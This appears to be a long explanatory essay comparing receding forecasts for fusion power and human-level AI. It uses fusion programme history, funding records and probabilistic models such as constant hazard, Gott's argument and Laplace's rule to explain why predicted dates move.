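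Takeda has a stake in the subject, as he described himself in Gizmodo in May 2026 as a co-founder of Kyoto Fusioneering, which develops equipment for fusion plants. But not all the faults in the review favour his industry. Counting the jokes made commercial fusion appear to approach more slowly, and the parabola exaggerated how quickly it had receded in the 1990s. He and his colleagues also published every quotation they used, so others can find the mistakes.

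### Measured progress

Physicists measure actual progress in fusion, as distinct from forecasts of it, with the triple product, which is a plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat. A reactor needs all three at once, though a high value of one can partly make up for a low value of another. According to the IAEA, the triple product had doubled every 1.8 years since the invention of the tokamak, which is nearly fiftyfold growth per decade.

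Fusion power rose even faster. Dean's *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* shows that the power produced in laboratories grew 100 million-fold in about twenty years, to more than 10 million watts by the mid-1990s. The official American date slipped by 25 years during the same period, so a receding date is poor evidence that researchers are making no progress.

A steady forecast date is equally poor evidence that researchers are making progress. The Joint European Torus set its record for Q in 1997, and Windridge reported in 2018 that the record still stood. Had the triple product kept doubling every 1.8 years, it would have grown about 3,000-fold between those years, and tokamaks would long ago have produced more power than it took to heat them. The IAEA's average therefore doesn't show the long pause in tokamak results, during which forecasters became more optimistic.

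### Ignition after seventeen years of delay

The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, has also missed forecast dates. In 1996 three researchers expected it to be finished in late 2002 and to reach ignition by 2005. Commercial fusion power could follow two decades later, according to *On Fire for Fusion*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of their article. They hoped to refute the joke, which in their version says fusion is always twenty years away.

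The facility did not begin operating until 2009. Its managers aimed for ignition in 2010 and then in 2012, but missed both dates (Fumento 2017, *State of the Union*). In 2016 the Department of Energy wrote that the question was now "if" the facility could reach ignition in its current configuration, not when. In 2018 the best result was still less than a thirtieth of the energy required for ignition.

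The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, seventeen years later than the researchers of 1996 had predicted, but only six years after the government had openly doubted that it would. Anyone who had concluded from the missed dates that ignition would never happen would have been wrong.

The achievement is still a long way from a power station. The fusion output was about 1% of the energy needed to make the laser beams, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). A plant would have to improve that ratio a hundredfold to break even, and by more than that to cover the energy lost in turning heat into electricity. The facility's purpose is to produce data for national security experiments, not to generate power efficiently.

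### ITER's start dates

Most public planning for fusion depends on ITER, a giant tokamak that 35 countries are building in southern France. Its designers want 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10. ITER will not supply electricity. Demonstration plants are supposed to follow it and do that, so a delay to ITER tends to delay them too.

When the partners chose the French site in June 2005, construction was due to finish by 2015, according to Physics World's *Europe beats Japan to ITER prize*. Physics Today's *Deal puts ITER in Europe, compensates Japan* gave an expected start date in the mid-2010s, after eight years of construction. The planned date for first plasma, when operators first switch the machine on, later moved to 2020 and then 2025. In July 2024 the ITER Organization announced a new plan to begin research operations in 2034.

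In both 2005 and 2024, ITER was therefore ten years from starting, so its slip rate over those nineteen years was 1. The comparison is a little unfair, because the machine will be more complete at startup under the 2024 plan than under the previous one. The date for running on deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that a power plant would burn, has slipped more slowly recently, moving from 2023 to 2035 and then, in 2024, to 2039. Fumento gives 2020 as the original date for first plasma, which makes the project look five years less late than the 2005 announcements do.

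### Private companies and the position in 2026

Companies have promised fusion much sooner than governments have. In 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin said it would build a test reactor within a year, a prototype within five years and an operational device within another five. By 2017 it had done little more than an experiment in confining plasma. The ten years ended in 2024 with no working reactor.

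Many more companies have since joined in. Takeda and colleagues cite an industry survey from 2022 in which three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. One publication in their review counted 38 private companies that year. Carlos Romero Talamás, the head of a fusion start-up, told Gizmodo that there were more than 50 by May 2026 and that most had not existed ten years earlier. These companies have no long record of forecasts, so it is too early to calculate a slip rate for most of them.

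The deadlines for two of the best-known promises have not yet passed. In 2023 the American company Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant it expected to start in 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is developing a compact tokamak, announced in 2024 that it would build a plant in Virginia and have it running in the early 2030s. In 2022 the White House adopted the goal of commercial fusion within a decade, or by 2032, which is eight years before the date in the 1990 plan.

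Optimism has also spread to the public. Takeda asked 4,000 people in Japan when fusion would first generate electricity, and the most common answer, chosen by about 27%, was "within 10 years".

As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. Romero Talamás expects some magnetic machines to pass a Q of 1 in the next few years. He thinks the next big milestone, a plant that produces more energy than all its equipment consumes, is likely within ten years, and that large-scale use will follow. Tammy Ma, who directs the fusion technology institute at the Californian laser laboratory, was less willing to name a date, telling Gizmodo that fusion was worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five", which would mean between 2036 and 2076.

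## Calculating what a moving date shows

A forecaster can say "thirty years" for seventy years without making a mistake, or say it once and be badly wrong, depending on how sure they were of the date and what they believed about the chance of success in any one year.

Suppose three forecasters each give a new technology an even chance of arriving within 30 years, and 70 years then pass without it. AI and fusion research are both roughly 70 years old in 2026. Because the forecasters had different reasons for their original estimate, one should still say 30 years, another should now say about 70, and the third was almost certainly wrong from the start.

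### The same chance every year

The simplest assumption is constant hazard, which means that the event is equally likely in every year in which it has not yet happened. If the median wait is 30 years, the chance of still waiting after t years is 2^(−t/30), which gives:

yearly rate = ln 2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.023, or about 2.3% a year

mean wait = 30 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 43 years

The mean is longer than the median because some waits are very long. About one in ten lasts a century or more.

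Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so a physicist would give any one atom an even chance of decaying within 30 years. If the atom is still there 30 years later, the right answer is again 30 years, because an atom's chance of decaying does not rise with age. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves makes the same point about an atom in an excited state with an average lifetime of 20 minutes. Learning that the atom is still excited after 15 minutes, he writes, "simply resets the clock".

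A forecaster who believes in constant hazard therefore has a slip rate of exactly 1, and their forecast stays thirty years away until the technology arrives. McCarthy repeated his range of 5 to 500 years for three decades, so its dates also moved one year later each year.

If the median wait is 30 years, the chance of 70 years without arrival is 2^(−70/30), or about 20%, so a wait that long is weak evidence against the forecast. The wait would have to reach 130 years before its probability fell below 5%. A 70-year wait is much stronger evidence against a forecast with a median of 10 years, which gives it a probability of 1 in 128.

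### A rate that nobody knows

Physicists can measure the half-life of caesium by watching many atoms, but nobody can watch fusion power being invented many times. A more cautious forecaster might assume that the yearly rate is constant but unknown. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord works out the consequences of this assumption. He shows that things that have lasted a long time can tend to last a long time more, even if the things themselves never change.

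Suppose that, before work begins, every rate between zero and some maximum K seems equally likely. The chance of waiting more than T years is then the average of the chances for all those rates:

(1 − e^(−KT)) ÷ KT

After a long wait the exponential term is tiny, which leaves roughly 1 ÷ KT. To find the chance of waiting at least t more years after T years without success, divide the chance of waiting T + t years by the chance of waiting T years. The unknown K cancels out:

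chance of waiting more than t further years ≈ T ÷ (T + t)

When t equals T, this probability is one half, so the median remaining wait equals the time already spent. After 70 years, there is an even chance of waiting more than another 70 years and a one-in-three chance of waiting more than another 140. The mean wait is infinite, because rates very close to zero remain possible.

Each year without success makes the higher rates less believable, so the forecaster's estimate of the rate falls even though the rate itself stays the same. The forecaster has learned that the technology is probably harder than they first thought.

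Under this elapsed-time rule, the implied date moves two years later for each year that passes. Turchi remembers this pattern from fusion briefings, where the expected wait always matched the age of the research programme. In his 2022 letter, he calls this a problem in which "the only time scale is the elapsed time". He thinks enthusiasm can influence predictions more than the available facts do in a technology's early, exploratory stage, and he does not suggest that the people giving the briefings had reasoned about unknown rates.

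Published fusion forecasts do not follow the rule either. The official American timeline was about 20 years in 1980, when fusion research was roughly 30 years old, and again in 2021, when it was about 70 years old. The rule may describe what forecasters should have said if they knew only how long people had been trying.

### Gott's argument

The same formula can be derived without using rates. In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Gott reasoned that the timing of the visit was not special, so the visit had a 50% chance of coming in the middle half of the Wall's life. If so, the Wall's remaining life would be between a third of its age and three times its age, or 2⅔ to 24 years. The Wall fell 20 years after the visit, which was within that range.

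Gott published the argument in Nature as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), and used it to estimate, with 95% confidence, that the human species will last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total. In its general form, the argument gives T ÷ (T + t) as the chance that something of age T lasts more than t further years. The elapsed-time rule applies this formula to the wait for a technology.

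Gott predicted with 95% confidence how much longer each of the 313 world leaders in power on the day the Nature paper appeared would stay in power, and later reported that 94.55% of the predictions had come true, assuming that no leader served past the age of 100. However, Caves points out that the intervals are so wide that the predictions are hard to get wrong. Each interval runs from 1/39 of the time something has already lasted to 39 times that. For Nature, then 123 years old, that meant anything from about 3 to 4,800 more years of publication.

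Caves also found a flaw in the reasoning. If you know that something is in progress but not when it began, you are equally likely to be in either half of its life. Once you know its age, you have to start from what you already believed about how long such things last and rule out only the lifetimes shorter than that age. Gott's rule gives a woman turning 50 an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150, figures that anyone who knows how long people live would reject.

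To test how seriously Gott took the rule, Caves collected the ages of 24 pet dogs and offered him a bet on each of the six oldest. Caves would bet $1,000 per dog, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves reported in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that he would have won every bet.

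Another of Caves's examples is more like waiting for a technology. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while assuming that all 30 teams had an equal chance each year gave 26%. They won in 2005. One win does not show which estimate was better, but it was reasonable to think that players and managers change too often for a 79-year drought to help much in predicting the next nine years.

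Caves concludes that the rule is the best available guide only when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale of its own. Turchi's description of fusion meets that condition, since its only time scale is elapsed time. Ord adds that if you apply the rule throughout the lives of many things, half the estimates will be too long and half too short, whatever the true pattern of lifetimes. But individual estimates can be far off, as they were for the dogs.

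### Laplace's rule

In the early nineteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun was to rise tomorrow, given that it had always risen before. His rule of succession starts by treating every probability of success per trial as equally likely. If the first n trials all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

Tom Davidson applied this rule to AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. He defined success as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and treated each year since 1956 as a trial. After 64 failures, the chance of success was 1 in 66 in the next year and 20% by 2036.

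Davidson then explained why this figure is too high. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so someone using it in 1956 would have given AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With two-year trials instead of one-year trials, the ten-year figure is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%.

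The second problem has a mathematical solution. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for ten years and want to estimate the chance of another ten quiet years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other treats it as ten trials and gets 11/21. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 1/2, or in general T ÷ (T + t), which is the elapsed-time rule again. This removes the arbitrary choice of trial length but not the initial optimism, and they warn against using the formula when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the wait so far has been short.

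Davidson solved this by starting with a much lower chance. Based on how long other ambitious research projects had taken, he chose 1 in 300 for the first year as his central figure, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. From that starting point, the 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. Someone who starts with a low estimate already expects decades of failure, so those failures change the estimate little. Combining several versions of the calculation, Davidson put the chance of success by 2036 at about 8%, though other choices he considered plausible gave figures from 1% to 18%.

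Another objection to all these formulas is that they treat each year as an attempt with the same chance of success, even though research accumulates. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that improving technology presumably makes success more likely over time. If so, a long run of failures is even weaker evidence about the years ahead.

### A confident date

Suppose a forecaster says "thirty years, give or take eight", and means a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight years. The forecaster is then giving about a two-in-three chance that the technology arrives between years 22 and 38, and only about a 2% chance that it takes more than 46 years. The chance that it takes more than 70 years, which is five standard deviations late, is about 1 in 3.5 million.

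Good's 1959 forecast of 20 years, to within a factor of 1.5, was of this kind. If he saw a two-in-three chance that the wait would fall in that range, and his uncertainty followed a lognormal distribution, his forecast implied about a 2% chance that the wait would last beyond 2005.

A confident forecast also doesn't justify repeating the same horizon. If 30 years pass without success, a forecast of "thirty years, give or take eight" implies a median remaining wait of about five years. A forecaster who gives the same estimate again has abandoned the first one and should explain what was wrong with it.

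The result changes a great deal if the forecaster had even a small doubt about the curve. Suppose they had said there was a 90% chance that the curve was right and a 10% chance that the technology would take centuries or never arrive. The chance of 70 years without success would then be about 10%, which is unremarkable. Few people who say "give or take" mean to rule out a large error as completely as a bell curve does, either. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there is not enough evidence for people to be sure when AI will transform the world.

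### Comparing the three forecasters

The table applies each set of assumptions to the same 70 years. When the rate is unknown, K is 5.3% a year, so that the initial median wait is 30 years.

| Forecaster's assumption | Chance of 70 years without arrival | Median remaining wait | Chance of arrival in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 20% | 30 years | 21% |
| Unknown rate | 26% | 73 years | 12% |
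| 30 years, give or take 8 | 1 in 3.5 million | About 1 year | Over 99% |

Two forecasters are usually compared by dividing the probability that one gave to what happened by the probability that the other gave to it. This likelihood ratio is the factor by which the evidence should change a reader's odds between them. Here it is about 690,000 to 1 in favour of constant hazard over the confident date. A reader who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the confident forecaster should now favour constant hazard by about 690 to 1.

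Seventy years of waiting favours the unknown rate over constant hazard by a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. That is very weak evidence for choosing between them, even though constant hazard now gives a median wait of 30 years and the unknown rate gives 73.

The same method shows how much the record supports a sceptic who said "never". If "never" was right, the record had a probability of 100%, five times its probability under a constant hazard with a median of 30 years. A reader who began with even odds between the two should now put the chance of "never" at about 83%. A reader who began by giving "never" a 5% chance should now put it at about 21%.

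### Why the date moves when nothing happens

A forecaster who expects to announce a later date next year has reason to announce a later date today. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) explains that a rational person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. The same applies to an expected date, which is the mean of all the dates the forecaster considers possible, so it should not drift in a predictable direction.

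This seems to condemn the constant-hazard forecaster, whose date moves a year later every year. It doesn't, because the condition is about the average over everything that might happen. In the coming year there is a 97.7% chance that nothing happens and the expected date moves one year later. There is a 2.3% chance that the technology arrives, and the expected date moves from 43 years ahead to the present. On average:

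0.977 × 1 year later = 0.0228 × 42.8 years earlier

The last figure is 42.8 rather than 43.3 because an arrival comes, on average, halfway through the year. The many small delays and the one large advance cancel out. But people only joke about technologies that have not arrived, so they see only the delays.

Augenblick and Rabin give a similar example from politics. A candidate will win if they get through three weeks without a gaffe, and has an even chance of making one each week. The chance of winning starts at 1 in 8. Each week without a gaffe doubles it, to 1 in 4, then 1 in 2, and finally certainty. Someone who looked only at candidates who made no gaffes would think observers were always too pessimistic.

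The condition is easier to check with probabilities for a fixed year. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard and says in 2020 that the median wait is 30 years gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2050. If the technology has not arrived by 2030, that chance should fall to 37%. The average over both outcomes is still 50%, because the forecast gives a 20.6% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 79.4% chance of no arrival, which leaves 37% (0.206 + 0.794 × 0.37 ≈ 0.50). A forecaster who still says 50% in 2030 must have had other evidence that raised the chance from 37%.

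Surveys usually report medians, which do not have to meet this condition. If the rate is unknown, the median remaining wait grows predictably as a long wait continues, and the mean is infinite. So, of these three figures, only the probability for a fixed year can be checked.

How quickly a date should move depends on the forecaster's uncertainty. If one forecaster assumes a constant hazard, 20 years without news should move the median date 20 years later, a slip rate of 1. If another says "thirty years, give or take eight", the same 20 years should move it only about one year, a slip rate of 0.05, because that forecaster already thought the technology was unlikely to arrive so soon. The second forecaster would need bad news to justify a slip rate of 1.

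A series of dates with no stated uncertainty therefore cannot show that a forecaster was irrational. Augenblick and Rabin prove more generally that, for any series of expected values, there are circumstances in which a rational person would very probably have produced it. Most of the forecasts collected for AI and fusion are single dates. The AGI-09 organisers asked for 10%, 50% and 90% dates, and surveys of that kind provide much more information.

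Probabilities are easier to test than dates because they can only range from 0 to 1. Augenblick and Rabin add up the squares of the changes in a person's probability for an event. For a rational person who starts at 50% and eventually learns the outcome, the total should average 0.25. In over three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found that the totals averaged about 20% more than they should have. Those questions were shorter-range, but the finding is a reason to suspect that some of the sharp revisions to AI dates are overreactions.

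### The coming decade

After 70 years of failure, the constant-hazard forecaster gives a 21% chance of success in the next ten years, and the forecaster with an unknown rate gives 12%. Someone who began with Davidson's 1 in 300 for the first year would give about 3%. All three forecasts are easily consistent with the record, so we cannot tell from it which to believe.

Information about progress can make a much larger difference. Suppose a technology needs three discoveries, one after another, and each takes 15 years on average, with a constant hazard. The expected wait for the technology stays at 45 years until someone makes the first discovery, then drops to 30 and stays there until the second. The chance of success in the next ten years is 3% with three discoveries still to make, 14% with two and 49% with one. Someone who knows only that the technology has not arrived cannot tell how many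 discoveries remain.

The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, but 15% when he counted growth in the computing power used to develop AI, because he expected computing power to grow quickly. He acknowledged that his method leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to their goal and how fast they are approaching it, which some people consider the most important evidence. Caves similarly argues that a Broadway play's attendance and balance sheet are a better guide to how long it will run than its age.

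Turchi thinks this separated electric rocket propulsion from fusion. Engineers could build and test new thrusters quickly and often, which gave them a measure of progress that did not depend on how long they had been trying. Useful fusion experiments may be too large and expensive to repeat so quickly, though Turchi sees more hope in start-ups whose designs are much smaller and cheaper.

The outlook for the next decade depends on whether the pace of progress has changed since the earlier forecasts. If researchers are progressing no faster than when their predecessors said "thirty years", the same forecast deserves little more trust now. If the yearly chance of success has doubled, the constant-hazard forecaster's probability of success within ten years rises from 21% to 37%, and no one could detect that change from the old forecasts.

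Under all three sets of assumptions, a year without success or other news leaves the implied date where it was or moves it later. The date in the repeated AI surveys moved earlier from 2016 to 2023, with a slip rate of −2, so something other than waiting must explain it, such as news of progress or a change in who answered. The slip rate of about 0.1 in official American fusion dates since 2003 is harder to interpret, because it could come either from good news that offset the passing years or from planners who were confident of their date all along.

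## Finding out why the date moves

A slip rate close to 1 has several possible causes. Planners may have been waiting for money that never came. Forecasters may have picked dates that suited them, or said "thirty years" because they had no idea how long it would take. Engineers may have run into problems nobody foresaw, or people may have changed the goal. The forecasts look much the same in each case, but budgets, forecasters' ages and the histories of particular machines help tell the causes apart.

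### The budgets in the 1976 plan

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) offered a choice of dates, each tied to a level of funding, though people usually remember it for a single date, around 2000. It described five funding paths, called "Logics", because the planners expected others in government to decide how much the country needed fusion and what to spend on it.

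| Path | Pace | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Except in the crash programme, an earlier plant would cost slightly less in total, because the government would pay the programme's running costs for fewer years. But it would need more money each year. On the aggressive path, annual spending would rise from $410 million in 1978 to just over $1 billion in 1995.

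The appropriations Congress made from 1978 to 1998, as listed in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), total about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars. That is 29% of what the aggressive path required. In 1978 and 1979 the budget was slightly above the path to a plant in 2005, but in 1980 it fell below that path and stayed there. By 1998 that path called for $683 million, and Congress provided about $99 million.

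If dates depend on budgets, a decision to spend less should push the date back immediately. This happened in 1976, when the administration chose a slower pace than the aggressive path. A congressional committee heard that a demonstration plant could not be ready before 2005 to 2010, though two years earlier officials had said the late 1990s. The committee called the slippage "unacceptable" and authorised more money.

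According to Dean, the committee that set the 2025 target in 1990 assumed annual funding would rise from $318 million that year to $620 million in 1996. Congress provided $244 million in 1996 and told the Department of Energy to stop working to a schedule.

Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, thinks this history explains the joke. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, he says fusion was thirty years away for decades largely because governments funded it at a "sub-critical level". Money arrived during the energy crisis of the 1970s and disappeared when oil prices fell. The programme then stagnated for twenty years because nobody invested enough to solve all the problems.

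Conn (1999) argued in *Reflections on Fusion's History* that major external events had caused both the big opportunities and the downturns, and that scientific achievements had never been enough to produce a large, lasting increase in support. If so, the budget cuts were at least partly an independent cause of delay, rather than just a result of slow progress.

### Whether more money would have been enough

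The planners of 1976 knew that their dates depended on more than money. Even with the aggressive path's full budget, they expected a tokamak demonstration plant in 1995 if the physics went well and in 2005 if it went badly. If the results were poor enough, they would have to reassess the whole approach.

Congress did pay for the first large machine in the plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which was meant to produce more energy than it took to heat the plasma. It started up in 1982 and set a record for fusion power in 1994, but its Q, the ratio of fusion energy to heating energy, was only 0.3, according to the Institute for Progress' *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024). The National Ignition Facility also had its funding and still reached ignition many years late. In 2011 a senior official at the Department of Energy said that "some science discovery may be required".

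Some fusion researchers accepted at the time that money was not their only difficulty. According to Herman's 1990 history of fusion, scientists never blamed their failure to develop a reactor on a lack of government money, although bureaucratic conflicts may have slowed them down.

Robert Hirsch, who began the work on the 1976 plan and had directed the American programme, later raised a more fundamental objection. He concluded that the tokamak itself was the problem. In *Fusion Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he cited a 1994 calculation that the core of ITER, which was then planned to be larger, would weigh over 60 times as much as the core of a fission reactor of similar power. He treated weight as a rough guide to cost. Radiation would also make the machine's parts brittle and radioactive, so operators would have to replace them by remote control. On this view,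 more money would only have produced an uneconomic power station sooner.

Hirsch's argument applies more to a commercial plant than to a demonstration plant, which only has to supply electricity. A reply in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for practical fusion power* (Physics Today) conceded that ITER would not prove fusion economically viable, but pointed out that teams in Europe, South Korea and China were designing demonstration tokamaks and studying the technical problems Hirsch had raised.

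The shortage of money is enough to explain why the United States had no demonstration plant in 2000, since the country never built the machines that were supposed to come first. Full funding might still not have produced one. Dean thought the ignition machine proposed in the 1990 plan would probably have worked by 2004, but nobody built it, so his estimate can't be checked.

### Conditions on AI forecasts

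Few AI forecasters attached a budget to their dates, but many relied on computers continuing to improve. Armstrong and Sotala describe a common type of forecast, "Moore's law hence AI", which predicts human-level AI for the year when computers reach some threshold, often an estimate of the brain's computing power. They point out that this works only if no new ideas are needed, which forecasters often failed to show.

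The hardware condition was met. By 2022 a graphics card sold to gamers could perform roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, the same as the number of instructions per second that Moravec thought a human-level robot would need. Researchers also began using far more hardware at once. In a 2022 study, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computing power used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since. Chips did not improve that fast, so much of the growth came from companies spending more on them.

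AI is a useful contrast with fusion, whose official dates slipped by decades when the money and machines did not arrive. AI got both, and the dates in Grace's repeated surveys moved earlier. Kurzweil and Vinge had based their forecasts on improving hardware, so they had little reason to change their dates.

Success also attracted money, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of funding. A neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest in 2012 helped persuade companies to invest, and better results brought in more investment. The comparison also doesn't prove that the hardware forecasters were right about why AI would improve. McCarthy's condition was a conceptual breakthrough, and people still disagree about whether the methods developed since 2012 count as one. In the 2009 survey of AGI researchers, a hypothetical $100 billion in funding moved the predicted dates by only a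 few years, so even the optimists expected money to matter less than it seems to have.

### Dates that suit the forecaster

Armstrong and Sotala describe the theory that predicting AI in 15 to 25 years suits researchers because it makes their work seem relevant, but nobody can prove the forecast wrong during their current careers. A researcher who predicts AI next year will soon have to explain what went wrong, and one who predicts it next century may struggle to find funding.

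The history of fusion research gives some support to the idea that predicting a distant date reduces funding. In 1971 officials told Congress that they might prove fusion scientifically feasible by 1980 if they had enough money, and Congress gave them more than they had asked for. A House committee expressed concern in the mid-1980s after the Department of Energy said practical fusion was 40 to 50 years off. Rowberg suggests that the realisation that fusion would take several more decades was a turning point in how Congress treated the programme. Between 1984 and 1988 the budget fell 37% after inflation. But oil prices were collapsing in the same period, so the long timetable may not have been the main reason.

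Researchers may also have expected less than the official plans projected. In *How long is the fuse on fusion?*, Dylla (2012), a physicist who joined the Princeton laboratory in 1975, recalled that scientists then did not expect fusion to contribute to the national energy supply in the foreseeable future. In 1976 the government published a plan with a demonstration plant as early as 1990. This is one person's memory after nearly forty years, and a demonstration plant would contribute very little to the national supply, but the recollection suggests a gap between official dates and private views.

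There is less evidence that forecasters choose dates to escape checking. The 1971 promise was for nine years ahead, and Helion's 2023 agreement with Microsoft was for only five. When the congressional committee learned of delays in 1974 and 1976, it authorised more money both times, so officials may have had little reason to avoid dates that could embarrass them.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Another theory is that forecasters choose dates they would like to be true. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, proposed the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, naming it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people tend to predict that an exciting technology will arrive at the latest date when they could still expect to be alive, which would be just in time if the technology might save them from death.

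Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to transfer their minds to computers, and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to Kelly, who heard about it from Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every forecaster. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that nobody kept the data. Kelly's own small search supported only the much weaker claim that many people predict the singularity within their lifetime.

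Forecasts of human-level AI do not fit the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's year of death for 55 predictions in their collection, and they subtracted it from the predicted year of AI. The two dates were within five years of each other for only 12 predictions (22%), about as many as one would expect if the differences were scattered evenly over half a century.

In a different test, AI Impacts used a later version of the same collection to check whether the predicted wait for AI depended on the predictor's age. If everyone predicted AI for their own eightieth birthday, a 30-year-old would say fifty years and a 70-year-old would say ten, so age and predicted wait would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which means that older people expected AI negligibly sooner and age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in the answers.

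These results are evidence against only one kind of wishful thinking. People of any age who long for AI might predict it too soon, and neither test would detect this. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it earlier. It also notes that the law might still hold for mind uploading, as Maes found, because uploading could save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would.

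### "Thirty years" as "I don't know how"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argued that distant dates often reflect what the speaker does not know. He wrote that people judge a technology by how hard it seems with the tools and ideas they have. If they cannot see how to build it, it feels decades away, and it can keep feeling that way until just before someone succeeds.

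His examples are people who doubted something they soon did themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was in charge of the first one. According to the Institute for Progress, Ernest Rutherford similarly said in 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Fermi's reactor was running nine years later.

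Stories like these are easy to find because the technologies worked. People rarely retell stories about inventors who said "fifty years" and were still waiting fifty years later. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also been saying "fifty years" long before any breakthrough was near. His examples therefore show that a distant forecast is poor evidence that a technology is far off, but they don't show that the technology is close.

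Ignorance can also make people optimistic. Lyman Spitzer, who started the fusion programme at Princeton in 1951, planned to find out within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, he hoped to have essentially a prototype power reactor running within a decade. He knew very little about how hot plasmas behave, so the problem looked easier to him than it was.

A forecast that expresses only ignorance should depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, two descriptions of nearly the same achievement produced forecasts of 45 and 122 years, which is hard to explain if respondents had worked out how AI would get there. Lack of practice may be part of the reason. Armstrong and Sotala draw on research showing that experts do best at repetitive tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right, but people forecasting human-level AI have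 usually had no results to learn from.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between "grind", which is progress through money and hard work, and "insight", which requires a new idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to predict. They give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, and note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem like it. Any such forecast would, they say, need a much wider margin of error. The Riemann hypothesis is at least an exact statement, whereas AI forecasters also do not know which ideas are needed.

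Ignorance cannot fully explain why the date moves for either technology. The 1976 fusion plan listed the machines needed, with the expected cost and start date of each. When Grace's team repeated its questions in 2023, the dates under both wordings were earlier than in 2022, so the respondents were reacting to something, even if they remained very unsure of the years.

### Optimistic schedules and unexpected obstacles

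People who do have a plan tend to underestimate how long it will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 test, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted an average of 34 days and took 55. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49. People imagine the steps of their own project and neglect how long similar ones took. Armstrong and Sotala note that project managers often make quite good estimates for projects they are not directly involved in.

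Fusion machines show the same pattern. The National Ignition Facility took about twice as long to finish as researchers had expected in 1996, and cost $4 billion instead of $2.1 billion. The redesigned ITER was supposed to cost $5 billion, but by 2024 the official figure was $22 billion.

But the planning fallacy alone would not keep a technology thirty years away. Suppose work always takes k times as long as planners expect. In one year they complete only 1/k of a year's worth of their schedule, so the finishing date moves later by the rest:

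slip rate = 1 − 1/k

For the students, k is about 1.6 and the slip rate about 0.4. For a project that takes twice as long as planned, the slip rate is 0.5. In both cases the end still gets closer every year. The slip rate between the *Science News* forecasts of 1968 and 2018 was 0.94, which would require the work to take about seventeen times as long as planned. Planners that optimistic would have left out most of the work.

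In the early years of fusion research, Spitzer assumed that the particles in a plasma would move independently of one another. His first machine reached only about half the expected temperature, and the plasma escaped much faster than predicted. The second reached a million degrees but had the same problem. Researchers kept discovering new kinds of instability, and the third machine, which Spitzer had hoped would reach 100 million degrees, reached only one million.

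American funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, yet progress remained slow, so lack of money does not explain these failures. Each new instability added unscheduled work, so the expected date could slip by more than a year in a single year.

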